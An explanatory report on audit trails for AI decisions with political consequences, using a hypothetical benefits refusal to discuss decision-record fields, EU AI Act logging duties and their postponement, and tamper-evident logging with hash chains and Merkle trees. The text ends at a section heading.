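# Audit trails for AI decisions: logging, attribution and cryptographic proof in systems with political consequences

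## What an audit trail of an AI decision has to show

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that an organisation keeps so that outsiders can later reconstruct and check what a system did. Accountants have long kept such records for money, and hospitals keep them for access to patient files. Public bodies and large platforms now need them for decisions they make with artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that has learned its rules from data.

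Many of these decisions have political consequences. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) listed some that computers had already taken over from people: counting votes, purging voter rolls, awarding welfare, choosing taxpayers to audit, directing police attention to particular people or neighbourhoods, and granting visas. Ten years later, the list must also include ranking and removing political posts and selecting military targets.

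The organisation that runs such a system holds the evidence about it and is also a party to any dispute over it. Publishing the rule does not solve this problem. As Kroll and colleagues point out, someone picked for a tax audit can read the published rule and still wonder whether an official applied it or acted on a whim. Ed Felten, who co-wrote that article, considers a public algorithm accountable if "a skeptical member of the public" can verify afterwards that a particular output was correct, a definition reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*. The evidence has to convince sceptics because evidence that convinces only those who already trust the agency is little use in an appeal or a contested election. In the Horizon, Robodebt and Dutch childcare benefits scandals, people could not effectively contest what an official computer system had produced about them.

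Outsiders can check little about an AI system from assurances alone, as a recent British exchange shows. An MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the UK's benefits, how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion investigators upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. On 22 October 2026 the department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and it gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, since a review is not a fraud referral, but an outsider cannot tell from them how many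 of the claims a model picks for review will end in a fraud investigation.

### One refused claim

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 20,000 claims a day. A machine-learning model gives each claim a fraud-risk score between 0 and 1. The agency has set a threshold of 0.75. Claims below it go on to payment, and the rest go into a queue for refusal. A language model (software that generates text) drafts a decision letter for each queued claim, and a caseworker approves, edits or rejects the draft. One company supplied the scoring model and another supplied the language model. These companies are the providers, and the agency is the deployer because it uses the models to make decisions.

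A woman applies for housing support on a Monday morning. Her claim scores 0.81. The reason given in the draft letter is that her circumstances "do not match the information we hold". A caseworker opens the draft at 14:02 and approves it at 14:03. The letter goes out, and the woman appeals.

If one claim in fifty crosses the threshold, the agency produces 400 draft refusals a day. At one minute each, a single caseworker can get through them all in under seven hours. The approval time alone does not show whether a human decided any of these claims.

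### What a learned model is

In an older system, a programmer would have written the rule as a line of code, such as "refuse if declared income exceeds £1,500 a month". Anyone who reads code can find that line and argue about it. A learned model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has adjusted until the model's outputs fit a set of past cases.

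Suppose, far too simply, that the scoring model uses two facts. Each change of address in the past two years adds 0.15, and each hundred pounds of rent above the local average adds 0.18. The claimant has moved three times and pays £200 above the average:

3 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.18 = 0.81

The training procedure calculated the weight of 0.15 from old claims and whether investigators had found fraud in them; no official chose it. If the provider retrains the model on another year's claims, that weight might come out at 0.12. The same claim would then score 0.72 and the agency would pay it, although nobody had changed the source code. This is why Kroll and colleagues think a reviewer can learn very little about a learned system from its source code, which shows the learning method but not the rule derived from the data. Real models have from a few dozen to many billions of weights, and in large models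 a single weight seldom means anything by itself.

An inference is one run of a trained model on one input. For the scoring model, an inference is the sum above. The language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "We have refused your claim because you", the token "did" might have probability 0.6 and "failed" 0.3. Two runs on the same file can therefore produce different letters. Kroll and colleagues recommend deriving all such random choices from one small recorded number, called a seed, so that a checker can replay the process. The replay works only if the record also includes everything else that influenced the run.

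### The questions an auditor has to answer

The claimant's lawyer wants to reconstruct what happened. The table lists the questions she has to ask and what remains unresolved even after she gets a good answer.

| Question | In the refused claim | Still open after a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agency decide? | Refusal of housing support, with the date and the exact letter | Whether the refusal followed from the claimant's data |
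| From which inputs? | Three moves and £200 of excess rent, as the model received them | Whether those facts are true |
| Which model produced the output? | The weights of the scoring model, the threshold, the language model and its instructions | Who put that version and that threshold into service |
| On whose authority? | The caseworker who approved, the manager who set 0.75, the legal power behind both | Whether the caseworker read the file |
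| Has anyone altered the record? | The stored score is the one from that Monday | Whether the entry was accurate in the first place |
| Is the set of records complete? | All 20,000 claims of that day have a record | Whether each record is right |
| Why did this claim get this result? | The contribution of the moves and of the rent | Whether either is a lawful ground for refusal |

Two of these questions have technical names. A record is tamper-evident if a checker can detect later changes to it, even if the design doesn't prevent them. Completeness means that every decision has a record. Tamper evidence does not imply completeness, though people often assume it does. An agency can keep unaltered records of the 19,990 decisions it is willing to defend and leave out the rest.

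*Brain API* (2026), which describes a system for governing AI agents, includes a small comparison of that system's detailed decision record with the log of an ordinary admission checker, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time. The test used six questions that an auditor might ask. On average, all six could be answered from the detailed record alone, but only two from the ordinary log. The log did not show the alternatives or which option was chosen, and it gave no way to reproduce the decision. The paper also reports re-deriving the choice from the detailed record in 10 cases out of 10.

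The gap is believable, even though the system's builders also chose the questions. The re-derivation result is weaker than it sounds. The test compares the option the system took with the top-ranked option that passed the policy check according to the record, so a record with a false policy result would pass just as easily.

More often, the records investigators need exist but nobody has linked them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs the model version live at the time, the prompt templates and text-generation settings, the controls that determined which customers saw the assistant, and the approvals behind all of these, including any emergency fixes. In many current deployments, that information is scattered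 across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper's second hypothetical is an assistant that drafts notes for doctors. There, the audit trail also needs to show how often the human accepted the draft with minimal edits, which the benefits agency should worry about too.

### Three meanings of attribution

People use the word "attribution" for three separate things.

Attribution to a model means establishing which weights produced an output. In November 2026 an MP asked whether the DWP uses any open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published for download) from a developer based in China, and the department answered that it does not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). A record that holds only a supplier's product name could not support such an answer, because a supplier can build its product on somebody else's open weights.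 Approving a model also does not establish that the approved version is the one in use. Kroll and colleagues describe American jurisdictions that had to certify their voting software and then ran updated, uncertified versions on election day. Some bodies keep no central record. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported that Britain's defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information.

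Attributing a decision to a person or body means establishing who answers for it. In the invented case, the candidates include the caseworker, the manager who set the threshold, the official who bought the system and both providers.

Attribution to a cause means establishing why the output was what it was. This is awkward even in the toy model, where the moves contribute 0.45 and the rent 0.36. Neither alone reaches 0.75, so "because you moved too often" and "because of your rent" are both incomplete explanations.

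An auditor can establish one of these without the others. She may be able to prove that a particular set of weights produced the 0.81 without knowing who chose the threshold, or know the caseworker's name but not what drove the score. The reason given in the letter can mislead her, because the language model generated it from the claim file and the flag, without access to the calculation behind the score. The letter shows what the agency told the claimant, but it is very poor evidence of why the scoring model flagged her.

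### Logging, traceability, transparency and accountability

These four words often appear as near-synonyms in policy documents.

Logging means recording events as they happen. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), a compliance log typically shows that a decision occurred and which system made it. A decision record, meaning the log entry or entries that describe one decision, must also include the available data, the model version, the thresholds and any human override. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) reports a survey of more than 25 off-the-shelf formats and finds that none captures everything required to reconstruct a decision, though the paper sets the requirements itself and proposes its own format. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026),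 engineers keep logs to run a system, while an auditor needs evidence that a third party can use to adjudicate.

Traceability is the ability to follow links from an outcome back to what produced it, but sources disagree about how far back the links should go. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites an international software standard that covers only how well one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls for much more, including how people created the system and for what purpose. The narrow reading requires the agency only to link the refusal to the weights and the 0.75, while the wide reading also requires it to produce the reasoning behind 0.75. The wide reading seems right for a public body, because the choice of threshold is a policy decision. It is harder to meet on a large platform, where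 many components and teams contribute to one ranking. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that earlier work specifies what should be traceable but does not map where the links break in a working recommender system of that size.

Transparency means that outsiders know what the rule is. If the agency published its weights, the claimant would still lack proof that it had used them in her case.

Felten defines accountability narrowly, as a matter of whether an outsider can verify an output. Ojewale and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires identifiable actors, a forum such as a court or regulator that can question them, and the possibility of consequences, with records supporting all of these. The broader definition is more useful here, because a claimant with flawless proof cannot hold anyone to account without a tribunal to take it to. Record keeping is also distinct from human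 oversight, and the EU's AI Act treats the two in separate articles. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) observes that logging can support oversight but does not satisfy that duty by itself. A log can contain the 14:03 approval even if the caseworker had neither the time nor the authority to refuse.

### Four cryptographic tools

Some of the questions in the table have mathematical help available, and four tools do most of the work.

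A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. If the agency sends an ombudsman the hash of each refusal letter on the day it posts the letter, the ombudsman can later compute the hash of the agency's copy and compare the two. If someone has rewritten a sentence, the hashes won't match, though the ombudsman can't tell from them which sentence changed. For large logs, engineers arrange hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets a checker test one entry without having the other entries.

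A bare hash is poor at keeping secrets. If the agency published the hash of either "pay" or "refuse", anyone could hash both words and compare. A commitment fixes this by mixing in a random value. To commit to a message m, the agency picks a long random r and publishes

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. Nobody can work out m from c, and the agency cannot later find a different message that fits. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed document in the hands of a third party. Say the agency publishes a commitment to its threshold in January. At the appeal it reveals r and 0.75, and the tribunal recomputes c. Had the agency lowered the threshold from 0.85 in March to catch this claimant, it would have no r that makes 0.75 fit. What the agency can do is lose r, or say it has. The tribunal then knows that something is wrong without knowing what, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that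 it might assume the worst about the missing contents.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If the caseworker's staff card holds such a key and signs each approved letter, the agency cannot later attribute the approval to somebody else. The signature proves only that the card signed the letter. A colleague may have borrowed the card, or its owner may have signed without reading the letter.

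A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Kroll and colleagues combine it with separate commitments to the decision policy, the inputs in a particular case and the outcome. The agency then proves that the committed policy, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome. In the toy case, the public could verify that secret weights and a private claim file produce a score of at least 0.75, without seeing either. For a learned model, the policy commitment has to cover the weights, because the code alone doesn't determine the rule. The method can also prove properties of the rule, for example that the score would have been the same if the claimant had been a man. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same two tools to court-ordered surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish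 commitments to their actions and prove in zero knowledge that they behaved consistently, without revealing the targets.

The proof covers only the calculation, not the steps before it. If a clerk had mistyped the claimant's rent, the proof would still verify.

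## Deciding what to record

A claimant's lawyer can use only what the agency recorded before anyone knew the claim would be disputed, so the agency has to choose in advance which fields to record. EU law sets a minimum, which is lower than some suppliers suggest, and a record that meets it could still leave most of the lawyer's questions unanswered.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, published in full in the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations that may make the system a risk or change it substantially, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use. The article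 requires this capability but gives no general list of fields to record. *Record keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, also finds no specific guidance in the Act on which data to record.

Article 12 is precise about only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. An example is a police camera that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. A passport gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity falls outside the definition, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces. For remote identification the logs must cover at least:

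- the start and end of each period of use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Even this list has large gaps. A draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so a camera van that runs all afternoon might log a single period. The list covers input data only where the search found a match. A man whom police stop after a false match should therefore be able to get the image that triggered it, but there may be no record of how many faces the van scanned. The list also omits the model version and the similarity score required for a match.

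Two other articles cover retention. Article 19, which activemind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a benefits dispute. If the agency deletes its logs on day 181 and a tribunal hears the appeal in month eight, the evidence will be gone. The tribunal might well doubt, though, that six months suited the purpose of a system that refuses housing support. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft is stricter and requires logs to be kept until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

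### Which systems, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists most of the politically important high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* includes checking whether recipients are "legitimately entitled", which reads like a description of fraud screening. The next entry, on credit scoring, exempts fraud detection, but the benefits entry has no such exemption in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The invented agency's scoring model therefore almost certainly qualifies as high-risk, assuming EU law applies to the agency even though it pays in pounds.

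It is less clear whether point 5(a) covers the language model, which drafts letters and does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. The European Commission excludes tools that pre-fill applications or only route a case to the right official, and a provider could argue that letter drafting belongs with these. If the argument succeeds, Article 12 covers the 0.81 but not the letter that the claimant received.

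Three other groups of uses in Annex III matter here:

- **Policing.** This group includes tools that assess the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will offend.
- **Migration.** The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* counts four high-risk uses, among them systems that help officials examine asylum and visa applications.
- **Elections.** The annex covers systems whose purpose is to influence a vote or how people vote. It leaves out campaign logistics tools whose output voters never see directly.

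A platform's ranking of political posts would qualify under the elections entry only if its intended purpose were to influence votes, and few platforms would admit to that purpose. Systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act, so it does not require logging for a military targeting model.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Late technical standards were one cause of the delay, as the Future of Privacy Forum's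 *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains.

Public bodies may have even longer to comply. Under the amended transition rule, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in service on the application date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that switches on its scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 12. It is unclear whether retraining on a new year's claims counts as a significant change of design. This matters because such a model's rule usually changes through retraining.

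### Does the Act demand tamper-evident logs of every decision?

Some compliance products give the impression that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires more logging than it does. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents, as a way to meet the article, a product that logs "every inference step into immutable audit traces" and protects the traces with chained hashes. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* lists the reference database and the identity of human reviewers as mandatory in logs for all high-risk AI, but Article 12 requires them only for remote biometric identification.

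Article 12 does not support the assertion. It never mentions tampering, hashes or signatures. It refers to events "relevant for" its three purposes and to a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A provider could argue that logging error reports, drift warnings (signs that incoming data no longer resemble the training data) and configuration changes meets that test, without a separate entry for each of the 20,000 daily claims.

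An agency has good reason to record every refusal, because any of them can be appealed and the agency cannot tell in advance which will be. A regulator could also argue that monitoring an error rate requires knowing how many decisions the system made, but a daily count and a random sample would be enough for that. Tamper evidence is worth having because the agency is a party to the dispute. These are sensible reasons to spend money on it, but a supplier who calls it a legal requirement is wrong.

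### The two logging standards

Standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical content, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, connects that content to the Act. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to conform to the Act's matching requirements.

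Neither standard was final in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its last draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, gives it the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still marks the European version as a final draft. The other standard, a European one, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication forecast for 30 May 2027. That would leave providers six months before the duty applies.

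The earlier public draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry with up to five parts: a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the data and a severity level. The organisation selects the events to log according to risk, and must justify its criteria in the technical documentation and identify its own requirements for protecting the integrity of the logs. The draft mentions checking for tampering only as something that logging "can include", so even the standard behind Article 12 requires much less than the suppliers describe.

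The required content leans towards engineering faults. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineers' association VDE, logs must capture error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. A wrongful refusal need not produce any error code, because the model computes 0.81 exactly as designed. However, the draft lists user requests and their outcomes as possible triggers for an entry, so the agency could log each claim if it judged the risk high enough.

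CEN's draft also shows that these logs are meant for authorities and providers. For the purposes of Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning for a competent authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These are product safety checks, and the definition does not mention the claimant or whether her claim was rightly refused.

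### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal rules come closer to providing what someone needs to appeal a decision. The 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to document the decisions of their automated systems. Before a system goes live, departments must also complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that covers whether the audit trail records all the system's recommendations or decisions and whether it identifies the exact version behind each one. The weakness is that a department loses points for answering "no" to either question, but that answer does not by itself block the launch.

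The main American document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal. These duties concern how agencies manage the system more than what they record about each decision. An agency could therefore set up an appeal process and still have few records of the decision to show the person appealing.

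### The decision record, field by field

The agency therefore has to choose what to record by working out what an appeal would require. The table shows a record, with invented values for the refused claim, that would let the claimant's lawyer answer most of her questions.

| Field | Entry for the refused claim | What the lawyer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Three moves, £200 of excess rent, and a hash of the full claim file | She cannot recompute the score or spot a wrong fact |
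| Scoring model | Hash of the weights file | She cannot tell this year's model from last year's |
| Score | 0.81 | She has nothing to compare a recomputation with |
| Threshold | 0.75, with the version of the settings file | She cannot say why 0.81 led to a refusal |
| Language model | The provider's exact version identifier | She cannot ask the provider about the right model |
| Prompt template | Version number, and the text after the software filled it in | She cannot tell who chose the vague wording |
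| Retrieved documents | Two passages of benefit guidance, with versions and hashes | She cannot tell outdated guidance from an invented rule |
| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature 0.7, seed 48213 | Nobody can try to repeat the run exactly |
| Letters | The draft and the version sent | She cannot see what the caseworker changed |
| Human action | Staff number, opened, approved, no edits | She cannot test whether a person decided |
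| Time | Each step to the second, with time zone | She cannot match the decision to the rules in force |

The scorer, the letter writer and the case system are separate programs that will each write part of the record, so a shared claim number has to link the parts.

**Inputs.** The record needs the values that the model received, which may differ from those on the claimant's form. She declared her rent, and the agency's software subtracted a local average from it. Suppose the agency updates its table of averages a month later and the figure for her area goes up by £50. Anyone who recomputes the score from her form then gets an excess of £150:

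3 × 0.15 + 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.72

The agency's own files would now suggest that it should have paid her. If the record includes the £200, the lawyer can see that the table changed and ask which average was right.

A hash takes little space, but it can't fully replace the inputs. The lawyer can use it to check a file that the agency produces, but it is useless if the agency has overwritten the file with her new address. A bare hash of two small numbers also would not keep them private. It makes sense to keep a snapshot of the inputs in a restricted store and a hash of the snapshot in the log. Personal data in logs raise further problems, which a later section on secret data covers.

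**Model versions.** A product name doesn't identify the model version, because a provider can change the weights and keep the name. The agency can hash the scoring model's weights if it holds the file. It probably reaches the language model over the provider's network connection and never sees the weights, so it can record only the identifier the provider returns. Tracing the model further depends on the provider's records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a provider could publish a signed pointer to the matching entry in its log, with hashes and version numbers but without the confidential contents. The agency would store that pointer with its decision.

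**Prompt template and retrieved documents.** A prompt template is a set of instructions with gaps that software fills in for each case. If the template contained the instruction "do not disclose fraud indicators", the agency is responsible for the vague reason in the claimant's letter. If the instruction was "state the specific reason", the model did not follow it and the caseworker did not correct the letter. Many systems also search a document collection and add the results to the prompt. Without a record of those passages, an investigator who finds a repealed rule in a letter cannot tell whether it came from the model itself or from an old page the agency had left in the collection.

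**Sampling settings and seed.** The scoring model's record does not need sampling settings or a seed, because the same inputs always produce the same sum. The language model's record needs the seed and the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. With both, a checker can try to repeat the run exactly, though the section on running models again describes some complications. The two values take only a few bytes to store, and nobody can recover a lost seed from the agency's other files.

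A log that records only hours and minutes can't show whether a caseworker glanced at a draft or read it quickly, which is what the tribunal wants to know. The 14:02 opening and 14:03 approval could be anywhere from one second to 119 seconds apart. The draft ISO/IEC standard requires timestamps precise enough for the type of event and its role, which for an approval must mean recording seconds.

The record should also include edits and rejections. A single unedited approval proves little, since the draft may have been right. But if one caseworker approves 400 draft refusals in a day and edits none, the pattern is evidence about every one of those refusals. The lawyer can find that pattern only if the agency logs approvals as carefully as changes.

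### Extra fields for agents

An agent is a language model that takes actions by calling tools, such as a database search or an email program. Suppose the agency replaces its letter writer with an agent that looks up tax records before it drafts. The record must then include every tool call, with the tool's name and version and the exact query, and every result. If the letter cites income that the claimant never had, a fault in the database or the query may have returned another person's file, or the search may have returned the right file and the model misread it. Nobody can tell which happened unless the record includes the search result.

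Several people have proposed common formats for such logs through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months and carry a notice against citing them except as "work in progress".

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a record format with twelve mandatory fields, including a timestamp, the agent's identity and software version, a session number, the type of action, its outcome and a link to the previous record. The seven types of action include tool calls, tool responses, decisions and escalations to a human. The record of a tool response must include a reference to the call it answers, so that an investigator can match the two.

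The draft's most useful idea is a field that shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A record written afterwards can show that an agent sent a letter but cannot prove that any check took place first. For high-risk systems, Sharif therefore requires the software to write one record with the authorisation before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another with the result.

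The format would still serve the claimant badly. The name of the language model is optional, and there is no dedicated field for the threshold, the prompt template or the sampling settings, although the first record of a session should include a hash of the agent's configuration. Inputs, outputs and tool results may appear only as hashes. This protects privacy, but the tax database will have changed by the time of the appeal, and the agency cannot recover last year's answer from its hash. Sharif allows raw data in a separate store with its own access controls, which an agency that faces appeals would need from the first day. The optional field for human involvement records interventions and overrides, so a caseworker who approves every draft unchanged might never appear in it.

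The draft is also unreliable on the law. It cites Article 12(2) for a rule that logging must conform to recognised standards, but the article contains no such rule. It gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duty, although it is dated three weeks after the postponement took effect. It also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on lifecycle processes. A claim that a product "implements the IETF audit format for the AI Act" would therefore need two corrections.

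### Records from before the decision

A perfect record of that Monday would show that the weights with a certain hash gave 0.81, but not where those weights came from or who had accepted them. Ojewale and colleagues put such facts in the same log as the technical events. Their framework follows a language model from its original training data through the choice of a base model, adaptation, evaluation and deployment to monitoring and incidents, and it works just as well for a scoring model.

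At each stage, software writes some entries automatically, such as the version of the training data, the evaluation results or a change of settings. People write three other kinds of entry. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset or a release. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a statement that somebody vouches for, such as "the evaluation is complete". Each entry written by a person includes its owner, the reason for it, the models or datasets it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

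For the benefits agency, the relevant part of the log might look like this:

- **12 January:** The provider registers the training data, two years of old claims.
- **2 February:** The provider logs an evaluation. It has no separate results for people in temporary accommodation, because the data contain too few of them.
- **9 February:** A manager waives the agency's rule that every large group of claimants needs its own test. The waiver runs until 30 June.
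- **16 February:** The same manager approves the model for use with a threshold of 0.75.
- **17 February:** The scoring service switches to the new weights.

The claimant applied in September, after the council had moved her between temporary flats three times. The agency had never tested the model on people like her, and its waiver for that test had expired ten weeks earlier. The missing test and expired waiver are a far better ground of appeal than anything in the model's calculation, but no field in the decision record contains them. The lawyer can find them using the hash of the model's weights, because the approval and the waiver both refer to it.

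Software can act on such entries as well as store them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding sector-specific rules to a common format, such as requiring a high-risk system to have an approval on file before any deployment. The agency could add a rule that raises an alarm when a waiver expires.

The paper's working example is an open-source Python library. It attaches to common training and serving software with a few lines of code, and it gives managers a command that requires an owner and a reason before it files an approval. This shows that the engineering is easy, but not whether officials will write honest reasons. The paper leaves studies of how people use such logs to future research. If the reason field reads "approved in line with policy" two hundred times, the entries satisfy the format, but an investigator learns almost nothing from them.

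Lifecycle entries also have to outlast the decision records that depend on them. In this example, a six-month deletion rule would have removed the February waiver in August, before the claimant applied. The agency should keep each entry as long as anyone can still challenge a decision made with that model.

### How much space it takes

Storage is seldom a good excuse for a thin record. A compact decision record with the numbers, hashes and version identifiers from the table might take 2 kilobytes. For 20,000 claims a day over 180 days, that comes to

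20,000 × 2 KB × 180 = 7.2 GB

With the full text of the claim file, prompt, retrieved passages and letters, a record might take 50 kilobytes:

20,000 × 50 KB × 180 = 180 GB

Seven years of full records would come to about 2.6 terabytes, which fits on one desktop hard drive.

The agency can also keep full text for only the 400 or so claims a day that cross the threshold and get a letter, and compact records for the other 19,600. That takes about 59 megabytes a day, or 10.7 GB over 180 days. The compact records of paid claims are worth the little storage they take, because without them nobody can compare the people the model flagged with those it let through.

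A large platform that ranks posts a billion times a day would need 360 terabytes to store compact records for 180 days and 9,000 terabytes to store full ones. It would have good reason to keep full records for a random sample of rankings and for every post it removes or deliberately demotes.

According to the draft ISO/IEC standard, logging also adds complexity and can slow a system down, and developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. For an agency whose decision affects 180 GB of storage, that uncertainty favours recording too much in the first months and trimming later, because the agency can delete a field that proves useless but cannot fill in one it never recorded.

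## Making changes to the log detectable

The agency keeps its decision records on its own computers, where its administrators can edit them. Once the woman who was refused housing support appeals, somebody might change her score, make the caseworker's approval look slower than it was, or add a waiver that nobody signed at the time. Schneier and Kelsey conceded in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Hashes and signatures can only ensure that a change leaves a mismatch, which somebody outside the agency then has to look for.

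### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. For entry number i, with content eᵢ, the logging software computes

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a row of zeros. Since each hash goes into the next, the latest one depends on every entry so far. When the agency signs that latest hash, it becomes a log head, a summary of the whole log at one moment.

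Suppose an administrator changes the opening time in the second entry below from 14:02:51 to 13:42:51, so that the caseworker seems to have studied the file for twenty minutes. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim scores 0.81 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Caseworker opens draft at 14:02:51 | b902 | e35d |
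| 3 | Caseworker approves at 14:03:04 | 41fa | 0c77 |

A checker who recomputes the chain gets the hash e35d for the second entry, but the log contains b902. The third entry also fails the check, although nobody changed its content, because b902 was used to compute its original hash.

The administrator can remove both mismatches by storing the new hashes. Anyone can compute H quickly. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured about 48 microseconds per entry for a chained log written in Python. At that speed the agency could rebuild 180 days of entries (3.6 million) in about three minutes, and the rebuilt log would pass every internal test.

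The administrator cannot change someone else's copy of the old head. If the ombudsman received 41fa on Monday evening, a chain that later shows 0c77 in the same place is evidence of tampering. Without such a copy, the chained hashes that compliance products advertise protect the log against accidents and clumsy intruders, but not against the agency.

### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain also takes a lot of data. To connect Monday's first entry to Monday evening's head, the claimant's lawyer would need a hash for each of the 19,999 later entries, or about 640 kilobytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the figure at 800 megabytes in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their design, which uses a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

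Take a log of eight entries. The software builds the tree in four steps:

1. It hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes, a to h.
2. It hashes these in pairs, which gives ab, cd, ef and gh.
3. It hashes those in pairs, which gives abcd and efgh.
4. It hashes the last two together. The result is the root, which the agency signs as the log head.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree with a given root. For the third entry, the agency gives the lawyer the hashes d, ab and efgh. She hashes her copy of the entry to get c. She combines c with d to get cd, then ab with cd to get abcd, then abcd with efgh to get a root. If this root matches the one in the ombudsman's copy of the head, her copy matches the entry the agency logged.

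Each extra hash doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and 2¹⁵ is 32,768, the agency's 20,000 daily records need at most 15 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the proof is

15 × 32 = 480 bytes

A single tree over all 180 days would need 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, which still fits in a QR code. The lawyer can't learn anything about other claimants from the hashes as long as each entry contains a random value, as in a commitment.

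An inclusion proof covers only one head. The agency could alter Monday's entries and sign a new head over the altered tree on Tuesday, and every inclusion proof against the new head would verify. A consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof, rules this out by showing that the later log contains the earlier one unchanged.

Suppose Monday's log had four entries and Tuesday's has eight. The agency gives the ombudsman one hash, efgh. The ombudsman combines Monday's root, abcd, with efgh and checks that the result is Tuesday's root.

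If the old log does not fill half the tree, the proof takes a few more hashes. Crosby and Wallach use the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. In a slightly simplified version, the agency supplies the hashes ab, c, d and efg. The ombudsman rebuilds the old root from ab and c, and the new root from all four. Both roots are built from the same ab and c, so the first three entries must be the same in both logs. The ombudsman can check this without seeing a claim, and can then discard the old head.

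Making changes detectable takes very little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it would have logged a day of the agency's events in under twelve seconds.

### Dropped entries and double logs

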